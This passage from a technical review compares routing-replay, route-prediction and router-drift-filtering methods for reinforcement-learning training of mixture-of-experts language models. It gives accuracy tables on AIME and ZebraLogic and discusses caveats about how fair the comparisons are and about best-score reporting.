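The comparison between R3 and PR³ is the most reliable part of the table because it averages three random seeds and uses the same settings for both. In that comparison, prediction added 2.3 to 3.3 points. PR² improved on R2 by 8 to 13 points, but Dong and colleagues report no repeated runs for that comparison.

Better matching of routes may not explain PR²'s larger gain in accuracy. With two updates per batch, the experts used in training agreed completely with the current router's choice in 76.9% of cases for plain GRPO, 88.8% for R2 and 91.5% for PR². Accuracy rose by less than 3 points from GRPO to R2 and by 9 points from R2 to PR², although the second step improved the matching much less.

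The gains were also smaller on other models. PR² beat R2 by 1.2 to 3.4 points on Moonlight-16B-A3B and by less than 1 point on OLMoE. The predictor takes less than 1% of the computation that the selected experts need.

### Dropping the answers that drifted most

Jin and colleagues object to replay in any form because it withholds the gradient from experts that the current router selects. They prove that this can bias the gradient relative to training with the current routes, as Zheng and colleagues themselves warned. The proof does not show how large the bias is in practice.

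An alternative, Router Drift Control, lets the training engine pick its own experts and leaves out the answers whose routes changed most. For each layer, the program calculates the share of an answer's expert selections that went to each expert, once for the rollout and once for training. The layer's drift is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. If the shares were 50%, 30% and 20% in the rollout and are 45%, 35% and 20% in training, the drift is ½ × (5% + 5%) = 5%. The program averages the drift over the layers and, among answers of similar length, drops the 8% with the highest average.

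This score can miss changes. If one token switches from expert 1 to expert 2 and another switches the other way, the shares stay the same and the drift is zero. Filtering also introduces its own selection effect, because the model gets less training on any kinds of answer that drift more than others.

Jin and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, always in combination with TIS. The table shows the average of the best accuracies on the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 competitions. For the last row, the rollout engine kept generating answers while training continued.

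| Setting | GRPO | GRPO with R3 | GRPO with TIS | TIS and drift filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 update per batch | 71.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 | 75.5 |
| 16 updates per batch | 46.7 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Continuous generation | 57.1 | 60.9 | 59.9 | 65.4 |

The last two columns show the effect of the filter alone. It made almost no difference on these two competitions when the answers were fresh, and added about 5 points when they were stale. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it added about 8 points with either 1 or 16 updates per batch but lowered the score by 0.7 points with continuous generation. Jin and colleagues did not try dropping 8% of answers at random, or dropping those whose token probabilities had changed most, so the benefit may not come from the routing information.

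The comparison with R3 is less fair, because R3 ran without TIS. This may have put R3 at a disadvantage, although Ma and colleagues saw no improvement when they added TIS to it. Jin and colleagues generated answers with 8-bit numbers and trained with 16-bit ones, and Zheng and colleagues found that R3 fails quickly without importance ratios in that setup. A run with both R3 and TIS would show how much of the filter's lead comes from the missing ratios.

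Jin et al. and Ma et al. both tested the model every five steps and reported its best score. Reporting the best score slightly favours stable runs, since a run that collapses at step 60 has 12 chances of a lucky result and one that lasts 180 steps has 36. It also leaves out what happens after the peak. With continuous generation, R3 did not collapse, but its accuracy declined late in training. Plain GRPO collapsed after about 100 steps, and its answers shrank from roughly 6,000 tokens to 2,000.

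We can't tell which method is best by comparing scores from different papers. R3's accuracy on AIME 2024 ranges from 36% in one of Dong and colleagues' settings to 75% in one of Jin and colleagues', although both used versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Dong and colleagues started from the base model, while Jin and colleagues started from a post-trained one. Neither paper compares predicted routes with drift filtering, and Jin and colleagues tested their filter only on this model.
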